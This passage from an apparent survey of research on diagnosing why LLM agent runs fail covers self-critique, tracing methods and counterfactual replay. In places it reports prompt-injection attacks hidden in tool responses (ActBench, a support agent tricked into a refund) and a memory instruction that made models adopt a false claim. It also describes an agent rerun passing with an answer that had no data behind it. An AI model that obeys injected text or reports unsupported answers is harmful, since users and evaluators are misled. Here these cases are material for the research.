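Chen, Su and colleagues tested whether the copy works simply by pointing the agent to the error, using Qwen2.5-72B on arithmetic. A second copy inside the agent's own reasoning raised the correction rate by only 6.7 points, compared with 53.3 for a copy in the memory block. Formatting accounts for part of the difference, since a copy inside plain tags with no role raised the rate by 23.3 points. A general warning in the prompt that previous thoughts might contain errors did not help. The agent then rejected the wrong claim in 3.3% of cases, compared with 16.7% for an ordinary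 request to audit.

The new label hardly changed the final answers. The agents often recalculated correctly without mentioning the wrong claim, so the label mostly affected whether they named the error. This is less important to someone who only wants the right answer, but it matters for failure attribution, where the whole task is to name the error, and for any later agent that reads the record and finds the wrong claim uncorrected.

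Relabeling only the wrong claim also requires knowing which claim is wrong. The researchers knew because they had put it there, but a planner would have to relabel every claim in its history or find the suspicious one first. Models with reasoning training also had less to gain. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20B rejected the wrong claim in 76.7% of cases without relabeling, and relabeling didn't improve this significantly. DeepSeek-R1 rejected it every time in a small check. A third reasoning model, Qwen3-30B, did gain 30 points from the memory label, so relabeling may still help some reasoning models.

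The travel run suggests another limit, because later agents accepted its wrong room price even though it came back to them from a shared store of notes, much like the memory block in this experiment. A model can check 5 × 16 by redoing the multiplication, but to check the room price it would have had to go back to the search result and find the unit. Chen, Su and colleagues found that models adopted a wrong claim from the memory block only 3.3% of the time by default, but adding one sentence that told them to treat the memory as true and not verify it raised this to 70%.

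### Review in a fresh session

If a model's own history gets in the way, having the same model review the work without that history might help. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that the reviewer reports.

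| Review | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Fresh session, with only the finished work | 28.6 |
| Same session, one review | 27.1 |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | 21.7 |

The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the same session (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple comparisons). It didn't clearly beat a single review in the same session (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper claimed that it did, but Song withdrew the claim after finding that the records of one run couldn't be verified and that the fresh session had come first in only one of three runs. Language may also have affected both the reviews and the scoring, because the fresh sessions wrote their reviews in English and the others wrote theirs in Korean.

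So the evidence that a fresh session helps is weak. There is stronger evidence that asking again in the same session is a poor use of a second review. Even the fresh reviewer found only 27% of the planted errors. The method also may not transfer well to a planner's history. A reviewer can find a wrong date calculation in the code without knowing how the code was written, but to explain a failed run, the reviewer needs the record that this method leaves out.

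### Why self-critique works on planning puzzles

The strongest evidence for self-diagnosis comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025). Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a complete plan and then checked it without help from an outside program. If the model judged the plan to be wrong, the plan and the critique went into the prompt for the next attempt, for up to ten rounds.

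On Blocksworld puzzles, in which a hand rearranges stacks of three to five blocks, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 85.5%. It reached 89.3% when five critiques voted on each plan, close to the 91.5% the model achieved with feedback from a program that checks plans perfectly. Accuracy on a set of delivery problems rose from 60.7% to 93.2%. The method also worked with other models, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on Blocksworld from 68.0% to 89.5%. These gains contradict any general claim that models can't usefully criticize their own plans.

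Further tests show where the gains come from. Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the critique prompt on 1,000 puzzles with three to seven blocks:

| What the critique prompt contains | First plan correct (%) | Final plan correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The rules of the puzzle and a procedure for checking each action | 55.7 | 79.5 |
| The procedure, without the rules | 56.0 | 74.4 |
| Only an instruction to verify each action | 55.2 | 64.0 |
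| An instruction to verify the plan by reasoning step by step | 56.1 | 57.5 |

For each action, the model looks up the conditions that must hold, checks whether they do, and writes out the resulting state. This amounts to simulating the plan, and the first action whose conditions fail is the error. Nearly all of the gain disappeared when the prompt only asked the model to reason about whether the plan was correct.

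In the puzzle, the model can reconstruct the world state from the text alone because the starting position is fully known, the rules are complete, and every action has exactly one result. The plan is also still a proposal, and a mistake in it hasn't changed anything yet. A planner looking back on a failed run usually can't reconstruct the state this way. In the travel run, the record was missing the unit of the room price, and careful simulation could not have supplied it.

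Even on puzzles, the gains were smaller on harder problems. On a difficult version of a grid-navigation task, accuracy rose only from 39.7% to 43.5%. The most common mistake in the critiques was approving a plan that didn't work. That is a serious weakness in an agent that would then carry out the plan.

These results fit the conditions that Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) identified in their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They found no convincing case of a model correcting itself in general tasks when its only help was a prompt asking for feedback. The exceptions were tasks unusually suited to self-correction, such as those whose answers break into parts the model can check separately. A Blocksworld plan breaks up this way. Kamoi and colleagues also found that self-correction works with reliable external feedback or after large-scale fine-tuning.

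### Learning from imperfect diagnoses

*My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents FAULT, a fine-tuning method that uses a model's diagnoses of its own runs to decide which steps reinforcement learning should discourage. Ordinary methods reward or penalize a run according to its outcome, and GRPO, which is widely used, gives every step of a run the same credit or blame. If all attempts at a task fail, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from them.

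Training starts with a teacher model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which reads the small model's runs and records each error's type, its step and an exact quotation from that step. A program discards any record whose quotation doesn't appear in the cited step, which removed 4.6% of the records. This check catches invented quotations, but not accurate quotations of actions that weren't mistakes. The small model learns to write diagnoses in the same form and then works without the teacher.

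During reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task eight times and diagnoses every attempt after seeing the outcome. By comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, the program estimates how strongly each type of error goes with failure, and gives it a price. If P is the total penalty for a run and hₜ is the sum of the prices of the errors found at step t, then step t receives the penalty

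δₜ = P · hₜ / (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T),

where T is the number of steps. In a run with an error priced at 1.0 in step 4 and one priced at 0.5 in step 9, for instance, step 4 gets two thirds of the penalty and step 9 gets one third. A cap on P keeps the penalty smaller than the difference in reward between success and failure, so a diagnosis can never make a successful run look worse than a failed one.

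With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, FAULT solved 91.0% of unseen ALFWorld tasks. GRPO solved 71.6% from the same starting point, and the best competing method solved 84.3%. Learning to write diagnoses seems to help by itself, since GRPO solved only 49.3% without it, although the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. FAULT had no advantage in question answering with at most four steps, where the outcome already gives a lot of information about each step.

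The diagnoses behind these results were mediocre. Before reinforcement learning, the model placed the most important error within two steps of the teacher's label only 48% of the time, even though ALFWorld runs last at most 30 steps. In 82 of 300 sampled failed training runs (27%), the step with the largest penalty was the one that an independent language model blamed. This is far better than chance, but a planner that repaired whichever step it blamed most would usually repair the wrong one.

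Training can tolerate some wrong diagnoses because it draws on thousands of runs. A wrong diagnosis shifts the model slightly in a bad direction, but other diagnoses can cancel it out as long as they are right more often than chance. Real outcomes determine the penalty for each type of error and remain the main source of reward, so a type of error that isn't associated with failure soon carries no penalty. A planner in the middle of a run has only one history and often no outcome yet. If it misjudges the cause of a problem, the wrong diagnosis enters its context, and its next action may depend on it.

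## Methods for searching a long record

A planner that diagnoses its own run must also try to finish the task, and its earlier mistakes are still in its context. A separate system only has to explain the failure, and it can read the log in pieces, keep notes, and return to the original text of suspicious steps. Some of these systems outline the log and retrieve passages from it, some map which steps relied on which, and others are models trained to recognize the faulty step. On sets of runs that average more than 100 steps, the best of them find the step marked as faulty in roughly a quarter of cases.

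### Outline and retrieval

RCTA, which Zhang, Feng and colleagues introduced along with LongRCA, starts by cutting the log into segments of at most 80 steps and usually no more than 32,000 characters. A language model reads each segment along with the task, summarizes what the agents were doing, and lists steps that may have contributed to the failure. Another call to the model combines the summaries into an outline of the whole run. The program then pools the listed steps, keeps at most 80, and fetches their original text so that the final judgment isn't based on summaries alone.

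For each candidate step where an agent was carrying out or checking work, RCTA then finds the latest earlier message in which another agent told that agent what to do. In the final call, the model receives the outline, the summaries, the candidate steps and these instructions, and determines whether the error was already in an instruction or began with the agent that received it.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RCTA found the marked step in 24.1% of LongRCA's runs, compared with 13.2% for ECHO, the best earlier method. ECHO, from 2025, also organizes the log into layers of context but then has several analysts vote on the cause. RCTA's lead was largest on software repair, where it scored 38.3% and ECHO scored 7.8%. On the much shorter service tasks, RCTA scored 25.0% and ECHO scored 22.2%.

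It is less clear which parts of RCTA matter. Zhang, Feng and colleagues removed them one at a time on the 200-run sample, where the complete method scored 28.0%. The score fell to 22.0% when they replaced the chosen candidates with evenly spaced excerpts, to 24.5% without the earlier instructions, to 25.0% without the guidance to reason backward from a step to its instruction, and to 26.5% without a final check that the answer is valid. None of these drops was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the sample was too small to reliably detect differences of less than about nine or ten points. RCTA's answers also vary between attempts. In three repeats on the same 30 runs, it scored 26.7%, 30.0% and 43.3%, and its answers in any two repeats matched in only 50 to 57% of runs.

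Retrieving earlier instructions seems to help RCTA when the step marked as the cause is itself a logged instruction from one agent to another. In the 41 of 200 runs where this was the case, RCTA found 51.2% of the marked steps with the retrieved instructions and 24.4% without them. In 39 other runs that had logged instructions but a different kind of cause, it scored 28.2% either way. This pattern fits the method's design, though the analysis was exploratory. The remaining 120 runs, including all the travel tasks, contain no explicit instructions of this kind, so this part of the method has nothing to retrieve.

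RCTA's intermediate results show that it fails both at retrieving the marked step and at choosing it. The marked step was among the candidates in 51.0% of runs, and among all the retrieved text in 63.0% once the instructions were added, but the final answer was right in only 28.0%. The search therefore misses the step in more than a third of runs. Better retrieval would solve that problem, but it would not stop the model from picking another step more than half the time when the marked one is in the retrieved text.

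### Tracing an error through its dependencies

*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim et al., 2026) focuses on the difference between a step that introduces an error and a later step that carries it forward. It first gives a model the task, the agents' roles and tools, and the wrong final answer, but none of the steps in between, and has the model describe how the task should be solved. Withholding those steps keeps the agents' flawed reasoning from shaping the description. FALAT then divides the log into windows, summarizes each at several levels of detail, and picks out steps that conflict with the description or with their own evidence.

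For each pair of suspicious steps, a model labels the later step as building on the earlier one, repeating it, correcting it, introducing a new error, or being unrelated to it. A separate label marks results that no later step used. FALAT drops candidates whose errors were corrected or never reached the final answer, and ranks the rest. It then assesses whether correcting each of the top three would have led to the right answer. Finally, it compares the chosen step with up to two steps on either side, in case the model settled too early on a plausible step near the actual mistake.

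On Who&When, FALAT found the marked step in 38.0 to 46.0% of the CaptainAgent runs and 22.2 to 29.1% of the Magentic-One runs, depending on the model. The layered summaries contributed more than the dependency labels. Removing the summaries lowered accuracy by 10.3 points on the CaptainAgent runs and 5.0 points on the Magentic-One runs, while removing the labels lowered it by 4.7 and 3.4 points. The 3.4-point drop is about two of the 58 Magentic-One runs.

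### Why FALAT did so badly on LongRCA

FALAT's 2.8% on LongRCA has no single obvious explanation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash can evidently run the method, because FALAT scored at least 30.4% with it on Who&When. Run length alone does not explain the result either, because on the 200-run sample FALAT scored between 11.0% and 18.0% with four other models, compared with 2.5% with V4-Flash. One of the four, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scored lower than V4-Flash with each of the other five methods.

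Long runs probably do hurt FALAT's performance in general. It processes its windows separately, and Rafi and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss dependencies between steps in different windows. A ten-step run has few such dependencies, but in the travel run the ambiguous search result and the final itinerary are almost 150 steps apart. FALAT is also designed to use information that LongRCA doesn't supply separately, such as the agents' system prompts. It also involves judging whether a correction would recover the expected answer, which is easier for a factual question than for a travel plan or a software patch.

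These problems would affect every model, so they don't explain why V4-Flash did so much worse than the others. The number of judgments might explain it. With n suspicious steps there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to label, which is 45 pairs for ten steps and 1,225 for fifty. A model that flags too many steps early on therefore has far more chances to label a pair wrongly, and only three candidates are kept. A technical fault in this combination of model and method is also possible. The range of 11 to 18% is probably a fairer estimate of what FALAT can do on long runs, and RCTA scored higher than that with three of those four models.

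### A graph that covers the whole run

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) deals with the window problem by giving the model the segment under examination in detail, along with summaries of all the others. This lets the model identify roughly where information came from and whether later steps used it.

DeFA builds two graphs, both with steps as nodes. The first records how steps depend on each other. A model works out the log's conventions, such as how a tool request is paired with its result, and a program uses them to link the steps. The model then adds links based on content, for example where a calculation uses a value retrieved earlier. The model uses this graph to list events that may have violated the task's requirements and to trace each one back to its source and forward to its effects. The traced links form the second graph, which shows how the failure spread. Finally, a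 model compares the steps in the second graph and chooses the decisive error.

One Who&When run required counting the films shared by two rankings. At step 12, a web agent retrieved a table that listed *Demon Slayer* tenth in the domestic ranking and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16, an assistant comparing the rankings left out *Demon Slayer* and put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten. Step 19 gave a count of five instead of six. DeFA linked the steps as 12 → 16 → 19. The table at step 12 was correct and step 19 only repeated the count, so the error occurred at step 16, the step the annotators also marked.

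DeFA scored 52.7% on Who&When with GLM-5.2, compared with 43.5% for the best of seven other methods. Deng and colleagues tested the effect of the second graph's links directly by removing them from the last stage while keeping the same steps and evidence. The marked step was available in 83.2% of runs in both versions, but accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2% without the links. RCTA also had trouble with the final choice even when the right text was available, and DeFA's result suggests that showing how the steps are connected makes that choice easier.

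The travel run would be harder for DeFA than the film question. The links from the search result to the room price and on to the budget are easy to draw, but the search result doesn't give the unit, so comparing it with the room price wouldn't expose the mistake. DeFA's accuracy also falls as runs get longer, to 17.2% on Who&When runs of 33 to 130 steps.

### Following each error to its repair

Most errors in a failed run don't cause the failure. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked every local error in 50 failed runs and found 381, or 7.6 per run. One error in each run is labeled in the benchmark as the cause of the failure. Of the remaining errors, the agents later repaired 62%, 31% persisted to the end, and 7% stayed unrepaired but had no effect, such as a miscount that no later decision used.

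TRAJDEBUG therefore follows each error through the later steps. A model checks the steps one at a time, reading the task and the current step in full, a medium-length summary of the previous two steps, and brief notes on everything earlier. To report an error, the model must quote both the wrong statement or action and the instruction, observation or earlier statement that it contradicts. The method groups reports of the same contradiction and looks for later evidence of a repair. It drops errors that the agent repaired with little effort or that had no visible effect, and keeps those that had a lasting effect, such as a wrong order, or whose repair took up more than half of the run. A model then chooses the cause from the remaining errors.

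In the travel run, this procedure should discard the $100 budget error, because the manager corrected it. But it might miss the room price error. Nothing in the log shows that prices are per night, so the model would have no line to quote against "$317 for 2 nights". The quotation rule guards against invented errors, but it can miss real ones whose proof lies outside the log.

With Qwen3-235B, TRAJDEBUG averaged 34.1% across seven sets of runs, compared with 25.7% for the same model with a single prompt. On 86 software runs averaging 120 steps, it scored 24.4%, compared with 17.4% for the single prompt. The levels of detail were essential. When Qi, Yin and colleagues replaced them with a log cut off at a fixed length, the average over two of the sets fell from 38.6% to 17.6%, below the 30.1% that the model achieved with none of the method's components. The later stages presumably searched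 for evidence that the cut had removed.

### Training a model to find the step

The methods above rely on general-purpose models and need no training data. A trained tracer needs many failed runs whose cause is already known, and labeling a long run by hand takes half an hour or more. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated the labels automatically. For each failed run, they gave DeepSeek-R1 the correct answer, used it to generate a small correction to the first step, and reran the system from there. If the run still failed, they moved on to the next step, continuing until a correction led to success. They labeled that step as the cause of the failure. They also injected errors into successful runs, much as Who&When Pro does. Together, the two methods produced more than 2,000 labeled runs in coding, mathematics and general research tasks.

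Reruns can succeed by luck, which would put some labels too early. Suppose a rerun has a 5% chance of succeeding for reasons unrelated to the correction. If ten steps come before the true cause, the chance that the search stops too soon is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 100 earlier steps, it is over 99%. Real reruns of the same task won't be independent, but the calculation suggests that this labeling method suits short runs better than long ones.

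Zhang, Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, with reinforcement learning. An answer in the right format earned the reward

R = ½ · exp(−d²/2) + ½ · A,

where d is the distance between the predicted and the labeled step, and A is 1 if the model named the right agent and 0 otherwise. The step term is 1 for an exact match, 0.61 for a miss by one step and 0.14 for a miss by two, so the model still learns something from a near miss. A miss by ten steps earns practically nothing, which could make learning slow on long logs.

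Without access to the correct answers, the trained model found the marked step in 37.3% of the CaptainAgent runs and 20.7% of the Magentic-One runs. The same model before training scored 5.6% and 3.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model of the time, scored 38.8% and 19.0%. Training made the small model about as accurate as the large one, but the newer methods that use no training now do better.

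### Learned representations and training without labels

Before training ReCast, Jin and colleagues checked whether a language model's raw activations already separated the marked step from the others. They used the silhouette index, which is near 1 when two groups form separate clusters and near 0 when they overlap. The best raw representation scored 0.17 on the Magentic-One runs and 0.03 on the CaptainAgent runs. A method that only looks for unusual activations would therefore have little signal for finding the marked step.

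ReCast adds a small network on top of a frozen Qwen3.5-27B. For each step, it averages the activations from selected layers and measures how far they are from the average in successful runs. The network turns these numbers into a new representation and a score for each step. Training moves the representations of the marked steps away from the others and raises their scores. On the Who&When runs, which were not in the training data, the index rose to 0.59 and 0.29.

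ReCast's network reads the steps in both directions, so in principle it can use what happened after an error, unlike the simple probes that Zheng and colleagues trained. But when Jin and colleagues replaced it with a network that scores each step separately, accuracy on Who&When fell only from 41.6% to 40.5%, less than the usual variation between training runs. ReCast therefore seems mostly to recognize steps that look wrong when they happen, which may be why it does so well on injected errors. It would probably struggle with errors that look harmless at first.

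ReCast's training set for these tests contained 1,496 failed runs with labeled causes. OAT, another method from 2026, doesn't need such labels. As Jin and colleagues describe it, OAT learns how a model's activations change over the course of successful runs, then attributes a failure to the steps that depart from this pattern. In their tests it found the marked step in 9.7% of the CaptainAgent runs and 5.2% of the Magentic-One runs, whereas always naming the first step scores 16.1% and 1.7%. On TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, OAT reached 17.4%, compared with 27.0% for ReCast. These results come from a competing team, and OAT's developers might get better results. One weakness of the method is that an agent also departs from the usual pattern when it recovers from a mistake or tries an unusual but valid approach.

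### Cost and longer runs

The table compares what each method needs and how it did on the longest runs in its tests. The scores come from different benchmarks and models, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Labeled failures needed | Model calls per run | Exact step on longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCTA | None | One per segment, plus two | 24.1% on LongRCA (average 156 steps) |
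| FALAT | None | Grows with windows and candidates | 2.8% on LongRCA; 11–18% with other models on a sample |
| DeFA | None | 8.7 on average on Who&When | 17.2% on runs of 33–130 steps |
| TRAJDEBUG | None | Grows with the number of steps | 24.4% on software runs (average 120 steps) |
| AgenTracer | Over 2,000, labeled automatically | One, by a small model | 20.7% on Magentic-One runs (average 52 steps) |
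| ReCast | 1,496 | One reading, with no written answer | 33.3% on Magentic-One runs (average 52 steps) |

RCTA needs a moderate amount of computation. At 32,000 characters per segment, an average LongRCA log needs at least six segments and therefore eight calls, and an average software repair log needs about 17. Zhang, Feng and colleagues caution that they didn't give each method the same amount of computation, so some of RCTA's lead may come from using more. ReCast could need much less because it never writes out an answer, but it requires access to a model's activations, which rules out most commercial models.

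The LongRCA results showed that RCTA's accuracy holds up comparatively well on longer runs. Published tests of the trained tracers used much shorter runs on average, so it is unclear whether their accuracy would also hold up.

The methods also find different errors. On the 200-run sample, RCTA found the cause in 23 to 35 runs that all five other methods missed, depending on the model. The other five together found it in 27 to 40 runs that RCTA missed. Combining the methods could work better than using any one of them, but only with a way to tell which answer to trust.

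### Does the diagnosis help the agent?

In several experiments, researchers gave these diagnoses to an agent, but only after its run had ended. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave AgenTracer's reasoning to three multi-agent systems over three rounds of attempts. Accuracy rose by 4.8 points for one system on GAIA and by 14.2 points for another on a set of mathematics problems. When GPT-4.1 wrote critiques using an older method called CRITIC, one system's accuracy on GAIA fell by 5.5 points. The agents received AgenTracer's full reasoning, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from naming the right step.

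Qi, Yin and colleagues had GLM-5.1 retry tasks it had failed, with TRAJDEBUG's diagnosis in its instructions. Average success across airline service, retail service and software tasks rose from 78.1% to 88.9%. Much of this gain may not come from TRAJDEBUG, because some failed tasks would succeed on a second attempt anyway, and the comparison doesn't include a retry without feedback. When the same diagnostic model simply read the failed run and wrote advice, success reached 87.3%. Judging by the percentages, TRAJDEBUG solved one or two more tasks in each set than this simple advice did.

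The other test of TRAJDEBUG avoided the retry problem by collecting diagnoses from a third of the tasks and giving them all to the agent as it worked on the remaining two thirds, which it had not attempted with this advice before. TRAJDEBUG's diagnoses raised average success by 5.7 points, from 78.2% to 83.9%, while the simple advice raised it by only 0.3 points. The 5.7-point gain works out to about ten more successes in 176 tasks, so the result is encouraging but imprecise.

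In another test, on new tasks, Deng and colleagues took Trace2Skill, a system that turns past runs into written instructions for later ones, and replaced its analysis of failed runs with DeFA's. With two models and two sets of starting instructions, accuracy on 100 spreadsheet tasks rose by 6 to 15 points, with an average of 9. Trace2Skill already learned from the same failures, so the gain comes from analyzing them differently, though DeFA's longer explanations may have helped as much as its choice of step.

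## Testing a suspected cause by rerunning the task

Researchers can test a suspected cause if they can restart the failed run from the middle. They restore the situation just before the suspected step, change the step, and see whether the agent now succeeds. In an October 2026 test, the best models' corrections led to success in about half of a set of persistent failures. But agents sometimes succeed on a second try without any correction, and it is hard to restore a situation exactly.

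### Why a diagnosis from the record is a hypothesis

A reader of a run's history can see that an event came before a failure, but not whether the run would have failed without it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) gives an example from its analysis of ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs, many of which contain an attack hidden in something the agent reads. The attack arrived in a response from a service in 84.9% of the runs where it worked, but it also arrived that way in 84.6% of the tasks that could be classified, so the first figure alone doesn't show that service responses are especially dangerous. After adjusting for the type of attack and the behavior it aimed at, the analysis found no clear difference between service responses and local files.

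A reader who looks only at failed runs can mistake a common behavior for a cause of failure. For example, an agent may skip a final check in most of its failed runs but also skip it in successful ones.

Expert labels have this problem too. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 runs from Who&When and considered the marked step uncertain in 14 of them. In seven of those, they found no clear error at the marked step. In nine, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own mistake, so more than one correction might have made the run succeed.

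### The replay procedure

Counterfactual replay tests a suspected step as follows:

1. Restore the environment and the agent's context to their state just before the step.
2. Change one thing, usually the agent's action, and show the agent the result.
3. Let the same agent continue without help several times, because its choices vary, and check each outcome.
4. Restore the same state again, repeat the original action, and let the agent continue equally often.

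The unchanged continuations in the last step measure how often the agent would have recovered anyway. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use the difference as their score. If Y is 1 for a successful continuation and 0 for a failed one, then replacing action aₜ with a′ at step t has the effect

(1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ),

where each sum covers k continuations.

Suppose an agent fails to book a meeting, and one judge suspects step 10, where the agent read only the first page of a calendar. When the agent reads the second page as well, 6 of 10 continuations succeed. But 5 of 10 also succeed when it repeats its original action, so the measured effect is only 10 percentage points and could easily be luck. Another judge suspects step 18, where the agent typed the wrong date. Correcting the date also leads to 6 successes in 10, but none of the unchanged continuations succeed,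 so the effect is 60 points. Without the unchanged continuations, the two diagnoses would look equally good, because both corrections succeeded 6 times in 10.

Small numbers of continuations give noisy estimates. With five in each group and success rates near 50%, the difference between the two groups' success rates has a standard error of about 32 percentage points. An average over many runs can still be precise, but judging a single run takes more than five continuations per group.

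In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) use a looser test, in which they try three replacements for a step and call the step responsible if any of them leads to success. They don't rerun the task with the step unchanged for comparison. If a run had a 20% chance of succeeding after an irrelevant change, at least one of three runs would succeed 49% of the time. They report repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%), but they executed the repaired runs only on a set of programming problems. On the other three task sets, which supplied 354 of the repairs, they used a model to predict the outcome.

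### What the main systems change

DoVer divides a failed run wherever the agents made a new plan, and has a model suggest what went wrong in each part. It then edits the plan or an instruction from the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others. It restores the state from a checkpoint saved during the original run. Ma and colleagues couldn't use Who&When's published logs because a list of messages isn't enough to restart the agents, so they collected new failures.

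DoVer ran each edited version three times. The reruns succeeded in 17.6% of cases on the Who&When tasks, 27.5% on easier research questions and 49.0% on mathematics problems. DoVer counted a diagnosis as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeeded, which happened for about 16% of the diagnoses on the Who&When tasks. Around 60% were inconclusive, often because the agents didn't carry out the edited instruction. In one case, the instruction was to jump to the bottom of a page, but the web agent had no tool for that. DoVer didn't include reruns without the edit, so it is unclear how many of the rescued runs would have succeeded anyway.

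*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies silent failures, in which the run produces a wrong result without any obvious error. The method proposes a faulty step, replays the run with a patch written for that diagnosis, and uses any change in the outcome to revise the diagnosis. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the patch is a repair message added to the recorded conversation. The controls include placebo repairs and repairs at the wrong step. It is not stated how the method restores the earlier state. A message is a larger change than a corrected action because it can also tell the agent how to finish the task. Canale and Soulis avoid this by allowing only one tool call and removing or shortening its free text.

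The basic test in *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) keeps earlier actions fixed, has the same model choose again at a given step, and reruns everything after it. This makes harmless early steps look important, because choosing again at step 2 also gives the agent a new chance to avoid its mistake at step 9. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which choosing again still clearly changes the outcome. In Shah's example, a customer's message tricks a support agent into granting a refund. Shah blames the decision to refund rather than the later call to the refund tool, because the outcome is already settled by the time of the call. This rule can pick a different step from the Who&When definition, which selects the earliest step whose correction would make the run succeed. *Causal Agent Replay* can also replace an action, an observation, the history or the model.

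Some failures need two mistakes. Shah tested a simulated process that fails only if two steps both go wrong, and the reported figures imply that each goes wrong 30% of the time when drawn again. Redrawing one step while the other stays wrong lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%, so each step seems to account for 70 points. But redrawing both lowers it only to 9%, a total effect of 91 points. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint effect, averages each step's contribution over the cases where the other is fixed and where it is redrawn:

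½ · (0.30 − 0.09) + ½ · (1.00 − 0.30) = 0.455.

Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, close to the exact answer. The tests used only simulated processes with known causes, so they don't show how well the method works on real agents.

Who&When Pro tests causes in the opposite direction, by injecting errors into successful runs. The steps before the error stay as recorded. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues inject errors for AgenTracer, they regenerate the whole run, so the earlier steps may change too. Injection gives good evidence that a particular error can turn a particular success into a failure. It doesn't show that agents make this error on their own, or that it caused any natural failure. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) points out that the agent has to continue live after the injection, because an edited transcript can't show whether the agent would have recovered.

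### ReplayRCA's results

Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failed runs from a simulated online shop, where agents issue refunds, handle product recalls and write to customers. The runs averaged 66 steps. Each model read a complete run and named one step and one replacement action. The agent that had failed then continued from that step five times with the replacement and five times without it. Using the same agent matters because a fix that works for a stronger model may fail for the one in use, as *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) warns.

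Grok 4.7 had the highest score, a gain of 51.3 points over the unchanged continuations, and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, a gain of 32.3 points. No difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Claude Haiku 5.5's score rose by 15.2 points when Canale and Soulis raised it. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model.

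These results are far better than the step accuracies on LongRCA, but a replay can count several answers as correct for the same run, whereas a root-cause label accepts only one. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40, a correction at either step may work. Canale and Soulis also scored each model by how often it chose the step that most other models chose. GPT-6 Astra came first on that measure but eighth on repair.

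The table shows their example, a 44-step run in which the agent owed a customer compensation for late deliveries but failed to send a complete email.

| Step | Replacement action | Models proposing it | Successes with the change | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | Send a new email | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 43 | Send a new email | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 34 | Look up one of the orders | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
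| 34 | Look up a different order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 42 | Change the amount of a refund | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The change at step 42 is one step away from the best correction, yet it seems to have made things worse. Step 42 would count as correct under a measure that accepts answers within five steps of the label.

The unchanged continuations have to start at the same step as the changed ones. Canale and Soulis selected failed runs in which the agent rarely recovered when restarted at its first irreversible action, succeeding 3.5% of the time on average. When they restarted the same runs at random steps without changing anything, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. A 30% success rate after a correction could therefore be a large improvement at one step and almost none at another.

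Most of the failures came from one small model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, only three tasks in a sample of 210 first attempts led to repeated failure, and the agent recovered from those 60 to 80% of the time on replay. A failure that usually disappears on a second try may have no single step worth finding, and such an agent could use less compute by just trying again.

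### Does a targeted repair beat trying again?

Trying again rarely works on harder tasks. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 536 failures from three multi-agent systems on web tasks, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its replay tool restarts the system and returns the recorded result for each model or tool call, after checking that the request matches the recording. At the chosen step, it switches to live execution. The table compares a repair at a suspicious step with simpler methods.

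| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and repair instruction at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.15 |
| Complete rerun | 3 | 6.90 |
| Complete rerun after self-reflection | 3 | 4.29 |
| Complete rerun with advice from a critic | 3 | 3.73 |
| Replay from a random step, without a diagnosis | 1 | 3.73 |
| Replay from the last step, without a diagnosis | 1 | 1.31 |

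The targeted repair fixed almost three times as many failures as three complete reruns. Replay alone can't explain this, because starting from a random step helped very little. The targeted method both chose the step and told the agent what to do differently, but Luan and colleagues didn't test these separately. The earlier Salesforce experiments suggest the instruction may matter a lot, since naming an error without giving the correct value hardly helped. The test also includes only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often the method would disturb a run that was going well.

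Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs from start to finish, three times each with the same settings, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. A rerun can also succeed without fixing the original problem. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, and the agents couldn't get the weather data. In a complete rerun, the system still lacked the data but answered 30%, with a note that it had relied on general historical patterns. The evaluator accepted the answer.

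### New tasks in place of a restored state

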